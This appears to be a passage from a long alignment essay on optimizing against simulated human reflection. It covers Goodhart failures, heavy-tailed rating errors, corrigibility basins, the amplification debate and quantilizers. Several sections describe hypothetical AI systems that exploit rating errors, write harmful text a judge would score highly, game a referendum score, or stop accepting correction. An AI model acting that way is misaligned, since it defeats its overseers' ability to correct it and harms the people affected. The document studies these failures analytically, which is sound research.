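Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements, and that the hard part was getting the right values into an AI's own preferences. Much of the discussion concerns who had predicted what, but for a simulated reflection it matters more whether a function that judges ordinary cases well would still work as a target for a powerful optimizer.

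Barnett says in the discussion that "weird bugs" might appear if someone optimized a human-level specification of values to the extreme. He hopes that large numbers of human-level AIs with good values would help to solve that problem. Nate Soares of MIRI said that GPT-4's moral knowledge was not in the right format to connect to a superintelligent optimizer. Daniel Kokotajlo described one way it could fail. An AI whose objective is to produce whatever a judging model would score highly might read about a harmful text that the judge would score highly. It would then write that text, even if its training had ended and nobody was rewarding it. David Krueger pointed out that the same AI might be safe as a chatbot but unsafe as a robot, because a robot has many more ways to exploit a difference between its values and human ones.

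Barnett's evidence is also limited because it concerns judgements that ordinary people make now, while the panel is supposed to report what people would conclude after a century of thought. A language model can match people's current judgements and still predict those later conclusions poorly. Good answers to ordinary questions don't rule out a rare blind spot either.

### When harder selection keeps helping

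Some errors do little harm even when they have no upper limit. Suppose the true values of plans follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, and each rating is the true value plus an independent normal error with standard deviation e. Among plans rated x, the average true value is

x · s² / (s² + e²).

With s = 1 and e = 0.5, this is 0.8x. A plan rated 5 is worth 4 on average, and a plan rated 10 is worth 8. The ratings are too high, which is the optimizer's curse again, but a higher-rated plan is always better on average.

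Searching more therefore helps. If the machine builds the top-rated of ten plans, the expected true value is 1.38. It rises to 2.90 for a thousand plans and 4.35 for a million. With a panel that made no errors, the values would be 1.54, 3.24 and 4.86, so the errors reduce the expected true value by about 11% at each search size. If the errors were four times as large, a plan rated x would still have an average true value of 0.2x, and more searching would still lead to better plans.

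A different kind of error reverses this. Suppose a second panel rates 999 of every 1,000 plans exactly right and overrates the remaining one by at least one point. The chance that an overestimate exceeds x points is 1/x³, so one in eight exceeds 2 points and one in a thousand exceeds 10. Whether the panel overrates a plan doesn't depend on how good the plan is. By the usual measures, this panel is much better than the first. The standard deviation of its errors is about 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the correlation between its ratings and the true values is above 0.998 instead of 0.89.

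| Rating above | How common such plans are | Share that the panel overrates | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | one in 43 | 1% | 2.4 |
| 3 | one in 690 | 7% | 3.2 |
| 4 | one in 17,000 | 47% | 2.8 |
| 5 | one in 89,000 | 97% | 0.9 |
| 10 | one in 940,000 | almost all | 0.3 |
| 50 | one in 125 million | almost all | 0.06 |

The second panel is nearly perfect for a search of a few hundred plans but almost useless for a search of a million, where nearly every very high rating results from a mistake. The panel's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential function. Exceptionally good plans become rare much faster than exceptionally large overestimates, so at some point most of the top ratings come from overestimates.

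### The theorems and what they assume

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. The error is X = U − V. They ask what happens to the average true value of the options rated above a threshold c as c grows without limit.

In the favourable theorem, the error X is independent of the true value V, and V has a finite average but no upper limit. Errors must also thin out so fast that the chance of an error above c + 1, divided by the chance of one above c, approaches zero as c grows. Normal errors meet this condition. The average true value of the selected options then grows without limit as the selection threshold rises. An option worth one point more than another needs one point less of error to pass the threshold. As the threshold rises, that point multiplies the option's chance of passing by a larger and larger factor, so better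 options make up more and more of those that pass.

Exponentially distributed errors are a borderline case. If true values are normal with standard deviation 1 and errors are exponential with mean 0.5, the average true value of the selected plans levels off at 2. Past a certain point, more searching neither raises that average nor undoes the earlier gains.

The unfavourable theorem again assumes that X is independent of V and that V has a finite average. It also requires V's tail to be sufficiently lighter than X's, and X to have a subexponential distribution, such as a power law or a log-normal. When two subexponential errors add up to an enormous total, it is nearly always because one of them is enormous. Under these conditions, the average true value of the selected options falls back to the average of all options, so the selection achieves nothing. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic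 Goodhart.

This happens because the error's heavy tail is nearly flat far out. If a good plan needs an overestimate of 999 points to pass and a bad one needs 1,001, they have almost the same chance of passing, because overestimates that large are almost equally likely. A plan could also pass by being extraordinarily good, but that is much less likely than an extraordinary error because V has a lighter tail.

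"Catastrophic" may be too strong a word for this result. If the error is independent of a plan's true value, a better plan is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one, so selection can't do worse on average than a random pick. How bad a random pick is depends on the options. Picking from the plans a city's planning department has drawn up would give the city an ordinary plan, while picking from all physically possible arrangements of the city's matter would probably give it rubble.

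Kwa and colleagues also study optimizers that face a penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour. They measure the departure by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of the AI's choices with those of a reference distribution. If errors are heavy-tailed, an AI can obtain an arbitrarily high average rating with almost no KL divergence by choosing enormously overrated options a small fraction of the time. With the second panel's errors, it could raise the chance of an overestimate above a million points from one in 10²¹ to one in 10,000. This would raise the average rating by about 150 points with a divergence of only about 0.004. If ratings were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.09 standard deviations.

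With light-tailed, independent errors, they conclude that true value instead grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Their printed proof seems to assume its conclusion, but a short argument works for tails lighter than exponential. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each option by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), where the rating U is the sum of the true value V and the error X. This factor equals e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). If X is independent of V, the second term does not affect the distribution of V, so the optimizer gets as much true value as it would if the ratings had no error.

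These results describe limiting behavior, but real ratings usually have a maximum. A panel that rates plans from 0 to 100 cannot produce an error above 100 points, so strictly speaking its errors are not heavy-tailed. This maximum may not help much. If the designers of the second panel capped its ratings at 5, the machine would choose at random among the plans at the cap, and the table shows that the panel overrates 97% of those. A cap at 3 would work much better, but the designers would have to know where to put it. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can also distort the objective. For example, a trading program that ignores differences among very large gains and losses misses much of what matters in trading.

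### Errors that depend on true value

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. The favourable theorem relies on it, but Kwa and colleagues say it "seems to be violated in practice". They tested two reward models, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate a text. The clearest results came from one of them scoring text written by a language model. Those scores looked approximately normally distributed, and a search for unusually high-scoring text found only modest scores, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed. But other researchers had found that optimizing against reward models eventually makes the results worse, which could not happen if the errors were both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

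In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a plan's true value V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The panel's error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and there is no error otherwise. This panel is right on average at every level of true value, and it rates every exceptional plan exactly right. If it were equally noisy everywhere, the average true value among plans rated x would be 0.2x, and a hard enough search would find excellent plans. Because it is accurate on exceptional plans, a hard search finds mediocre ones, since only plans between −1 and 1 can be overrated. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true value as zero. It should be 1, because plans near the top of the noisy range need the smallest errors to get a high rating. Their point still holds, since making the panel more accurate on the best plans has made the search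 much less useful.

Dependence can also make a search harmful, even when errors are normally distributed. Suppose plans vary in quality, with a standard deviation of 1, and in surveillance, measured relative to a typical plan. Real people would subtract surveillance from quality, but the simulated residents have come to like surveillance, so they add it. In plans by human planners, surveillance has a standard deviation of only 0.5. The average true value of plans rated x is then 0.6x, so the panel is a useful guide. A machine proposes a wider range of plans, in which surveillance has a standard deviation of 1.5. The average true value is now −0.38x, so plans with higher ratings tend to be worse. The same panel was trustworthy on the planners' proposals because none of them involved much surveillance.

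### Features that the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates the model behind Neth's example of happiness and beauty with a website that recommends content. The website's designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Only revenue is easy to measure. The designers tell the system to maximize just revenue and engagement.

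Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5 units, and someone who checked on the system at that point would have seen only improvement. The total then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being approach zero.

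The same example supports Grace's distinction between a missing component and a slightly wrong one. If the objective includes all four features but gives revenue 10% too much weight and well-being 10% too little, the state it ranks highest has a true total of 19.95, so the error lowers the total by only 0.25%. If the objective leaves out well-being entirely, the total is 17.3. The wrong weights do little harm here because a small reduction in one feature allows a nearly equal gain in another, whereas the optimizer gives up an omitted feature entirely.

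In this example nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can otherwise be unlimited: if some omitted feature can fall far enough, optimizing the proxy eventually takes the world below any given level of value. Their main condition is that, for any level of value, the possible worlds at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, nobody can push one feature towards infinity while keeping the total value up. The result holds even for a proxy that includes 999 features out of a thousand. They also find that people can in principle avoid the loss by revising the proxy as conditions change.

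In a simulated reflection, the panel's omissions therefore matter more than its mistakes in weighing. Training on a great deal of human behaviour should prevent most omissions, though not those that come from the artificial environment, such as the missing food reserves.

### A guarantee that allows for dependence

At the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, Cassidy Laidlaw and co-authors presented a bound that doesn't require independent errors. It needs only the correlation r between rating and true value among ordinary options, and a measure of how far the optimizer has moved away from those options. The measure is chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare options much more heavily than KL divergence does. With everything in standard deviations of the ordinary options,

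gain in true value ≥ (1/r) × [gain in rating − √((1 − r²) × divergence)].

The proof splits the rating into a part proportional to true value and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The square root limits how much of the gain in rating could come from the remainder.

Choosing at random from the top-rated tenth of ordinary options has a chi-squared divergence of 9. If ratings are normal and r is 0.9, the bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the optimizer chooses from the top hundredth instead, the divergence is 99 and the bound no longer rules out a loss. Raising r to 0.99 would restore the guarantee, at about 1.3 standard deviations, but choosing from the top thousandth would remove it. To keep the guarantee, designers must reduce 1 − r² roughly in proportion to the fraction of options they choose from. A machine that picks the best of ten million plans would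 need a panel whose ratings are almost perfectly correlated with true value to keep the guarantee. The bound describes the worst case, so the actual result may be much better.

### What errors a simulated deliberation would make

Nobody has measured the errors of a simulated reflection that lasts for centuries, so any claim about their distribution is inference. If the error in a verdict were the sum of many small, unrelated slips, its distribution would be approximately normal. Suppose a verdict starts 1 point too high, and each of a hundred steps of reasoning adds or subtracts 0.2 points at random. The chance that it ends up more than 10 points too high is then a few in a million.

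But each step of deliberation builds on earlier ones. Residents who accept a wrong premise in the first year may use it in every later argument, so each step can magnify or shrink an existing error. Suppose the error starts at one point, and each of the hundred steps instead multiplies or divides it by 1.2, with equal chance. The final error then has a roughly log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. It has about a 10% chance of exceeding 10 points and about a 0.6% chance of exceeding 100. Each step looks as harmless as before, so checking the steps one at a time would not reveal the difference.

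Deliberators also correct themselves, which should reduce such errors but may not make large ones very rare. Suppose each step halves the existing error with probability 4/5, doubles it with probability 1/5, and adds a small new one. Errors usually shrink, and their distribution stabilizes. But the chance of an error above x falls only about as fast as 1/x², because several doublings in a row are not very unlikely. For the tail to be light, correction would have to be reliable for large errors in particular. It might be, since large errors tend to be easier to notice, unless the mistaken premise has also changed what the residents count as an error.

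A wrong premise can also affect many verdicts at once, and it would rarely shift them all equally. Residents who wrongly conclude that consent doesn't matter will overrate plans in proportion to how much they override it. Overriding consent also makes a plan worse, so the error depends on true value, as it did with surveillance. This dependence seems more likely to cause problems than exactly how heavy the tail is, especially for a panel whose ratings stop at 100.

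Designers could run the reflection many times from slightly different starting points and compare the verdicts. If a few runs disagree wildly with the rest, path-dependent errors are probably large, and using the median verdict would help a great deal. If each run has a 1% chance of badly overrating a plan, and the runs err independently, the median of five runs has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so. However, all the runs share the same models of the residents and the same artificial environment, so taking the median would not remove errors that come from those.

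## The view that reflection can correct its own errors

The simulated residents might themselves find the mistakes that every run shares, since a large part of reflection's purpose is to find mistakes. Christiano relies on this possibility. He thinks a rough simulation can lead to good decisions if the people in it realize they may be wrong and look for a way to check.

### A rough model as a pointer

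Christiano advises designers not to write human values into a machine directly, either by modelling a mind or by describing the values in words. He would use an imperfect model only to arrive at an instruction such as to do whatever people want, and recommendations such as to ask people when the time comes. He doubts that the fragility of value is a strong objection to such proposals, because these are much easier to get right than a full account of what people want.

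Suppose a defect makes the city's models of its residents favor surveillance. If officials ask the panel to design a police system, the defect affects the design. If the panel instead recommends a trial followed by a referendum, the defect does much less damage, because the real residents don't share it. The recommendation directs officials to the people whose views matter, and those people supply the details.

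Some invented figures illustrate how much this could help. If a full description of what residents value has a hundred independent parts, and the panel gets each part right 99% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is about 63%. To recommend a referendum, the panel might need to get only three things right: who the residents are, what counts as asking them, and what counts as a free answer. At the same accuracy, the chance of a mistake is about 3%.

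The simulated residents must also want to ask the real ones. After a century of discussion they may think the real residents are badly informed, and they may be right, since the simulation was meant to go beyond present opinion. A referendum next spring would lose that advantage unless the real residents also get time and help to think. The panel could recommend that too, or it could recommend a second simulation with better models. The reflection would then be one step in a series, and the outcome would depend on whether each step improved on the last.

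### The basin of attraction

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, argues that reflection would correct its own errors in some systems. He uses "corrigible" broadly, for an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. Most agents would prefer their successors to share their own preferences, so an agent that has inherited a distorted version of what its overseer wants will pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would like it to understand them better.

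A range of imperfect starting points therefore leads towards the same good result, and Christiano calls this range a broad basin of attraction. He compares the usual picture of AI development to walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal, and his own picture to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

A simple rule illustrates such a basin. Suppose each generation's error, in points, is the previous generation's error squared and then divided by ten. An error of 9 falls to 8.1, then 6.6, and is about 0.3 after five generations. An error of 11 rises to 12.1, then 14.6, and exceeds 200 after five. Designers can therefore start with some error, as long as it is below ten, but the two cases look much alike in the first generation.

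Christiano gives some reasons to think designers can start close enough. An AI doesn't need an accurate model of people to predict that they want it to switch off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. He also thinks it is easier to judge whether a plan would mislead someone than to invent a plan that would. And a more intelligent AI should be better at predicting what its overseer would object to.

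He also acknowledges that some small changes to a mind would certainly take it out of the basin, so designers have to build agents that are unlikely to have those errors. He sets aside the danger that a learned predictor fails on unfamiliar inputs, and says that learned corrigibility is not adequate protection against it.

Christiano's argument covers agents that accept correction because their overseer wants them to. Its more important limit for simulated reflection is that it doesn't cover an agent that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with the overseer. If the agent's goals differ slightly from the overseer's, he says, the two become adversaries. He adds that the same can happen when an AI infers its overseer's values and gets a slightly different answer from the one the overseer would reach on reflection.

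An AI that maximizes the verdicts of a simulated reflection looks more like that adversary than like the agent in the basin, because it stops accepting correction once it is certain what the reflection, as defined, would conclude. The people inside the simulation could still be in the basin if they want others to correct them.

### Errors that deliberators notice and errors they endorse

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes people whose values seem mistaken by their own standards. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing. Francene would rather visit New York than San Francisco, San Francisco than Los Angeles, and Los Angeles than New York, so she keeps paying to exchange her ticket and ends up with the one she started with. Betty is passionate about a cause only because she wants to impress a friend,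 and would disown the feeling if she knew its cause.

Simulated residents could find a false figure in a flood forecast, notice that two of their verdicts conflict, or realize that they tend to side with whoever speaks first. In each case they already accept a standard that the error violates.

Other errors violate no standard that the deliberators hold. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes properties of this kind. An AI that can modify itself has such a degree of freedom when it could have either of two properties and would choose to keep whichever it had. Basic goals are the standard example. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want those people to die. An AI that wants only paperclips would likewise refuse to become kind.

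Yudkowsky contrasts wrong goals with faults such as not understanding general relativity or crashing at a picture of a dolphin. An AI that is improving itself will probably fix those faults without being told to, but it won't fix its goals, because by its own standards nothing is wrong with them.

He thinks the same is true of an agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. Suppose someone tells the panel that a certain monument will save 10²⁰ lives in the distant future, and the residents' prior probability for such claims is one in 10¹². The expected benefit is 100 million lives, so the residents rank the monument above every flood barrier, and checking the arithmetic doesn't change the ranking. Residents whose prior lowered a claim's probability in proportion to its size would ignore the monument, but neither group could show the other where it had gone wrong.

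The same omission can produce an error that reflection can correct or one that it can't. Residents who have never felt hunger may undervalue food reserves, but they can read about famines and allow for their lack of experience. If the modelling has also removed their concern for hungry people, they can read about the same famines and see no reason to change their minds.

Suppose false beliefs raise the panel's rating of some plan by 8 points and an altered basic value raises it by 1. Suppose also that each decade of deliberation halves the error from false beliefs but doesn't change the error from the altered value. After a century, false beliefs add less than 0.01 points, so the total error has fallen from 9 points to about 1. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the altered value, which the panel would defend.

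In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, Christiano agrees that such properties won't correct themselves. He proposes that designers build a system that defers to actual or hypothetical human judgement, instead of choosing the right settings in advance. The system would start with an interim prior and an interim decision theory (its rule for turning beliefs and values into choices), then replace both with whatever people would endorse on reflection. Designers need a way to make an AI defer about values anyway, so he thinks they could also use it for the prior and the decision theory. In *Indirect decision theory* he says he is not yet convinced that people can't delegate decision theory to an AI.

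Deference could correct the AI's own settings, but the result is only as good as the judgement the AI defers to. A modelling error that altered the simulated residents' values does no harm if the AI defers to real people, but an AI that defers to the residents adopts their altered values. Christiano's pointer is therefore safest when it refers to real people outside the simulation.

Real people may have the same problem. Wei Dai (2022) points out in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* that an overseer's present preferences may be a distorted version of what the overseer truly values. People may give too much weight to a current ideology and have habits that protect this mistake, such as admiring moral certainty, avoiding opposing arguments or choosing advisers who agree with them. A corrigible AI that helps them do what they want could help them preserve such mistakes.

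Wei Dai concludes that Christiano's argument needs a second basin of attraction, around people's true values, so that people and AI together move towards those values from a distorted start. If that basin exists, it would also help an AI that tries to learn human values directly, so corrigibility would lose some of its advantage over that approach.

One commenter replied to Wei Dai that the basin may be wide in some directions and narrow in others. A process that checks its reasoning against its best current idea of good reasoning could remove mistakes faster than it adds them, because people are less likely to be wrong about broad principles of thought than about particular values. Another commenter worries that a series of steps, each seemingly reasonable to the people alive at the time, might lead to any of several stable societies, some terrible by present standards. Both could be right,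 because checking arguments may correct bad inferences without changing the values people argue from.

### Combining many imitated people

Christiano's plan for capability amplification depends on similar self-correction. Designers would train an AI to imitate a person who works on a problem for a short time, perhaps a day. Many copies of the imitation would then exchange messages and answer harder questions than any one of them could. Like a simulated panel, this group combines many imperfect copies of people. The designers would train a new AI to imitate the whole group, and repeat the process. In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a critique of the plan, and Christiano added replies.

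Yudkowsky argues that a system made of good parts may not be good itself. Decent people could run a computer program by hand, each changing a few symbols according to rules, and their decency would not affect what the program did because none of them would understand it. In a simulated city, a hundred thousand residents might each approve one harmless page of a plan without anyone noticing that the pages together describe a police state.

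He does find exact imitation very attractive. If an AI learns to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube, testers can check that a program works, but it is much harder to check that the program doesn't also do something else, such as secretly send radio signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have that person's properties and no hidden additional ones.

Yudkowsky thinks the kind of error in an inexact imitation matters. He would be fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano whose only defect was being slightly less intelligent. He would be less comfortable with a copy that people can't tell apart from Christiano, because it could still differ from him in any way that people are unable to detect. He imagines a group that sends a quadrillion messages, where an adversary could corrupt the final answer by altering a billion of them, or one in a million. An imitation could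 therefore be faithful in almost every message and still let the adversary corrupt the answer.

Yudkowsky also objects more directly to relying on reflection, using the Go program AlphaGo as a contrast. AlphaGo improved by searching ahead, training a network to reach the same conclusions faster, and searching again with the better network. The rules of Go determined who had won. A network that had only its own evaluations of positions might, if run for longer, just settle on wrong ones. Christiano replies that he expects people, even those with little time, to eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face. Yudkowsky grants that a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do good things, but he doubts that the same holds for less able imitations that each last a day.

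Christiano's main answer is that he never assumed a system made of good parts must itself be good. He holds that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures. He aims to start with agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. The imitations might make constant mistakes and even fail at the task, but no optimization pressure would push those mistakes towards harm. He agrees that exact imitation is implausible. He hopes instead that a smarter overseer can inspect a weaker agent's reasoning, and that other techniques can prevent the worst failures.

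When a critic objected that such pressures obviously exist, Christiano replied that he aimed to remove them and had not claimed to have done so. He named three possible sources: people's deliberate efforts to compete, selection for the ideas that spread best, and imitated people who begin to pursue harmful ends.

Selection among ideas seems especially relevant to a reflection that lasts centuries. If one doctrine gains followers 1% a year faster than its rival because it is easier to remember, the ratio of its followers to the rival's will grow about twentyfold over three hundred years, even if the doctrine is false and nobody intends this. Residents who know about the effect could correct for it, but only if the doctrine hasn't changed what they accept as an argument.

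### Handing the result to an optimizer

If Christiano achieves his goal and nothing inside the reflection pushes it towards harm, any remaining mistakes are accidents. But a machine that searches for the highest rating will still tend to select the accidents that raise ratings, so its use of the verdicts brings back the pressure that Christiano kept out of the deliberation. In the 2018 exchange, he accepted that even aligned agents can together carry out misaligned optimization, and that amplification works only if it avoids this.

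Self-correction still helps. Suppose the panel misjudges its usual one plan in a million, and further deliberation corrects 99% of those misjudgements, so that only one plan in 100 million is still misjudged. A machine that draws ten million plans then has about a 10% chance of drawing a misjudged one, when before it was almost certain to. If it draws a billion plans, it will draw about ten misjudged ones. Correction therefore lets the machine search a hundred times as many plans at the same risk. More deliberation of the same kind may not repeat that gain, because the remaining misjudgements are the ones the panel failed to notice.

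Whether the residents can correct their errors depends largely on what they give the machine. If they give it a finished utility function, they can't revise it when the machine finds a plan they never imagined. Christiano's 2012 proposal works this way, although its deliberators would know how the AI would use their answer and could write a cautious one. If the residents instead judge each plan as the machine proposes it, they can study the strange ones before the city builds anything. They may catch many errors, but the search will then favour plans whose faults they miss.

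The residents could also hand over a pointer, such as a recommendation to ask the real population, so that correction could continue for as long as the city lasts. But if the designers turn that recommendation into a score, such as the share of real residents who say yes, the machine has a reason to get that answer by any means that works. The pointer protects the city only if the machine follows the recommendation as the panel meant it, which Christiano's corrigible agent would try to do but an agent that maximizes the score would not.

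In *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025), the alignment researcher Abram Demski makes a similar distinction. He says that Alice endorses Bob's opinion if she expects to adopt it once she learns what it is. An AI could learn to predict what people endorse and then search for whatever they would endorse most, but he expects that the top result would probably exploit some flaw in how people decide whom to trust. He would rather have the AI check whether each step of reasoning is legitimate, so that it gives no weight to conclusions people reach because someone manipulated them.

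Demski also hopes for a basin of attraction, but he says a working argument for one would have to state the assumptions under which errors are likely to shrink instead of multiplying. It would also need a measure of closeness such that no system close enough to the ideal can go catastrophically wrong. He offers neither yet, and warns that an AI that rules out many ways of manipulating people but misses a few could easily be catastrophic. Christiano calls his own version "not at all formal", so for now the basin is a plausible conjecture about some systems.

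### Whether reflection has a correct end point

An error can be corrected only if there is something to be right about. Carlsmith examines a view he had been inclined towards, that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of that person would value. An ideal judge of the time is someone whose answers match the actual time, but on this view there is no independent truth about value for an ideal judge to match. The idealized person's attitudes determine what is valuable, so what is valuable depends on which idealization counts.

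Carlsmith imagines a version of himself that has full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with light that bounces between tiny mirrored machines, for reasons it can't explain to him. He would prefer a world of happy puppies, but the being says this would be a terrible mistake. The being may have understood something precious or lost touch with everything he cares about, and Carlsmith asks whether there is any fact about which is true.

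The outcome may also depend on the route that reflection takes, even on the order in which someone reads two books. A novel that contains no falsehoods might turn altruists into egoists. Designers could let people's present attitudes decide which kinds of reflection count, but people disagree about that too. Designers could also accept any process that people would approve of after going through it. Carlsmith thinks this test is too easy to pass, because someone who brainwashed a person into maximizing paperclips could probably also make them see the experience as enlightenment. A panel's satisfaction with its own conclusions is therefore weak evidence that it has corrected its errors.

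Some conclusions would still be mistakes, such as devoting oneself to eating bricks or torturing cats, because Carlsmith thinks hardly any plausible idealized version of him would do so. Designers could count a verdict as an error if nearly all reasonable reflections would reject it. That standard rules out the worst plans, but it leaves a wide range of verdicts that are neither correct nor mistaken.

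A strong optimizer may make the choice within that range very important. Suppose the same residents could reflect in three equally careful ways. They would rate a housing programme 70, 72 and 75, and a plan to fill the valley with mirrored machines 98, 5 and 10. If the designers happen to simulate the first reflection and maximize its rating, the city gets the machines. The simulation has made no error, but the residents would be appalled by this outcome after either of the other reflections. Comparing all three would have revealed the disagreement, and the median ratings would have favoured the housing.

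In another essay, Carlsmith describes how the thinking behind much discussion of AI risk leads people to distrust more and more agents, including other humans, to optimize the universe according to their values on reflection. He responds to the problem by treating idealized versions of himself as advisers. He imagines a ghostly copy of himself that can explore all of space and time and create a civilization of further copies. He would defer to these ghosts readily at first, but less readily as they became harder to understand. He insists that the decision to defer remains his. This is close to passive use of a simulated reflection. It requires someone outside the simulation who can still decline the advice, and a machine that simply maximizes the simulation's verdict gives no one that option.

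## The view that the search should be limited or made cautious

Carlsmith can always decline what his ghostly advisers recommend. Some researchers would build a similar restraint into the machine. They expect any simulated reflection to contain errors, but they think it can still be useful if the machine doesn't pursue the highest ratings without limit. Some would have the machine search less, while others would let it search widely but discount doubtful ratings.

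### Searching far enough but no further

Armstrong, who introduced the idea of siren worlds, also suggested two ways to avoid them. Siren and marketing worlds score higher than anything else, but he expects them to be much rarer than good worlds. Inspectors could therefore decide what counts as acceptable and pick at random among the worlds that qualify, or they could look at a limited number of random worlds and take the best.

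To illustrate the second method, he supposes that one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. Inspectors who examine 10^101 random worlds can expect about ten acceptable ones, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 22,000. The chance that the sample includes a siren or marketing world is about one in 10^19. That risk doesn't become serious until the search approaches 10^120 worlds. The range of safe search sizes is enormous with these figures, but nobody knows the real frequencies, and no search size would be safe if siren worlds were as common as acceptable ones.

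One commenter objected that a smaller sample doesn't change the proportions. A random world is 10^20 times as likely to be acceptable as to be a siren or marketing world, however many worlds the inspectors look at. Armstrong replied that the inspectors don't choose at random from the sample. If it contains ten acceptable worlds and one siren world, they choose the siren world every time rather than one time in eleven, so the risk grows with the size of the sample.

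The commenter accepted this but objected that the highest-rated world, though it may not be the best, is not necessarily worse than a typical acceptable world. If ratings and true value were unrelated among acceptable worlds, the top-rated one would be as good as the others on average, and limiting the search would gain nothing. Armstrong therefore needs a reason why worlds with extreme ratings would tend to have low value. His marketing worlds provide one, because the resources a world uses to impress inspectors can't be used for its inhabitants. How often this happens is an open question.

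Another commenter proposed examining worlds in random order and stopping at the first acceptable one, which Armstrong agreed was better. With his figures, the chance of choosing a siren or marketing world falls to one in 10^20, and the inspectors don't need to know any frequencies to decide when to stop. But they have no reason to expect anything better than an ordinary acceptable world.

Nobody could examine 10^101 worlds. Armstrong makes the more practical suggestion of considering only futures that depend on, say, 25 yes-or-no decisions, such as which charities to support. This gives about 33 million futures, many of which may be acceptable because people chose the decisions for their importance. He adds that none of the decisions may switch on an AI that maximizes the inspectors' ratings, since that AI would carry out the wide search the inspectors had avoided. The safety here comes more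 from human judgement about which options are realistic than from the small number of options.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, turned a similar idea into an exact rule. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced her design, the quantilizer, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. It works in three steps:

1. The designers choose a base distribution, which gives every option a probability. For the city, this could be the probability that a human planner would propose a given plan.
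2. The machine ranks the options by rating and keeps the highest-rated ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability.
3. It picks one of those at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If planners would propose each of a thousand plans equally often and q is 0.01, the machine picks one of the ten highest-rated plans. With q = 1 it imitates the planners, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over everything they might propose.

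The design limits the harm that bad ratings can do. Let g(x) be the base probability of option x, and h(x) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Step 3 divides the base probabilities of the remaining options by q so that they add up to 1, and all other options get zero. So h(x) ≤ g(x)/q for every option. Now let c(x) be any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of. Then

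Σ h(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ g(x)c(x).

The expected cost is at most 1/q times what it would be if the machine had imitated the planners. Suppose q = 0.001 and the panel's blind spot covers one in a million of the plans that planners might propose. If c(x) is 1 for plans in the blind spot and 0 for the rest, the probability that the machine chooses a blind-spot plan is at most 0.000001/0.001, or 0.1%, even if the panel gives every such plan a perfect score. The machine that took the best of ten million plans was almost certain to choose one.

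Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected rating. The guarantee must hold for every possible cost, including one that falls on a single option, so no method that meets it can make any option more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. Under that cap, a method gets the highest expected rating by giving as much probability as possible to the top-rated options, which is what a quantilizer does.

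A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing N options from the base distribution and taking the best, a simpler method that is almost as good. An option can be chosen only if it is drawn, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability. Taking the best of a thousand plans therefore gives the same 0.1% limit. Armstrong's limited search is a version of this method in which the base distribution is a random choice among possible worlds.

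The same discussion compares quantilizers with the KL penalty that developers often use when they train language models on human feedback. The penalty limits an average, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely each option can become. This difference matters when errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example of such errors, an AI with almost no KL divergence could raise the chance of a huge overestimate from one in 10^21 to one in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 could raise it only to one in 10^18.

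A common worry is that an agent that settles for less than the maximum might build a maximizer, because doing so is often an effective way to reach a modest target. MIRI answers that building a maximizer is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If planners would hardly ever hand the city over to a maximizer, a quantilizer based on their behaviour would hardly ever do so either.

### The price of the guarantee

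The cap on how often a quantilizer picks plans in the panel's blind spot also limits how often it picks brilliant ones. If planners would propose a brilliant plan once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 picks it at most once in a million, even if the panel rates it perfectly. Suppose the value of the planners' proposals is normally distributed and the panel makes no errors. The top thousandth of proposals then average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 4.9 for the best of a million. The designers could get closer to 4.9 by lowering q, but when q reaches one in a million, the limit on the chance of picking a plan in the blind spot rises to 100%, so it no longer provides any protection.

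A 0.1% risk may be tolerable if the worst plan in the blind spot produces an ugly bridge, but probably not if it destroys the city. The limit also applies to each decision separately, so over a thousand unrelated decisions, the chance of choosing at least one plan from the blind spot could be as high as 63%.

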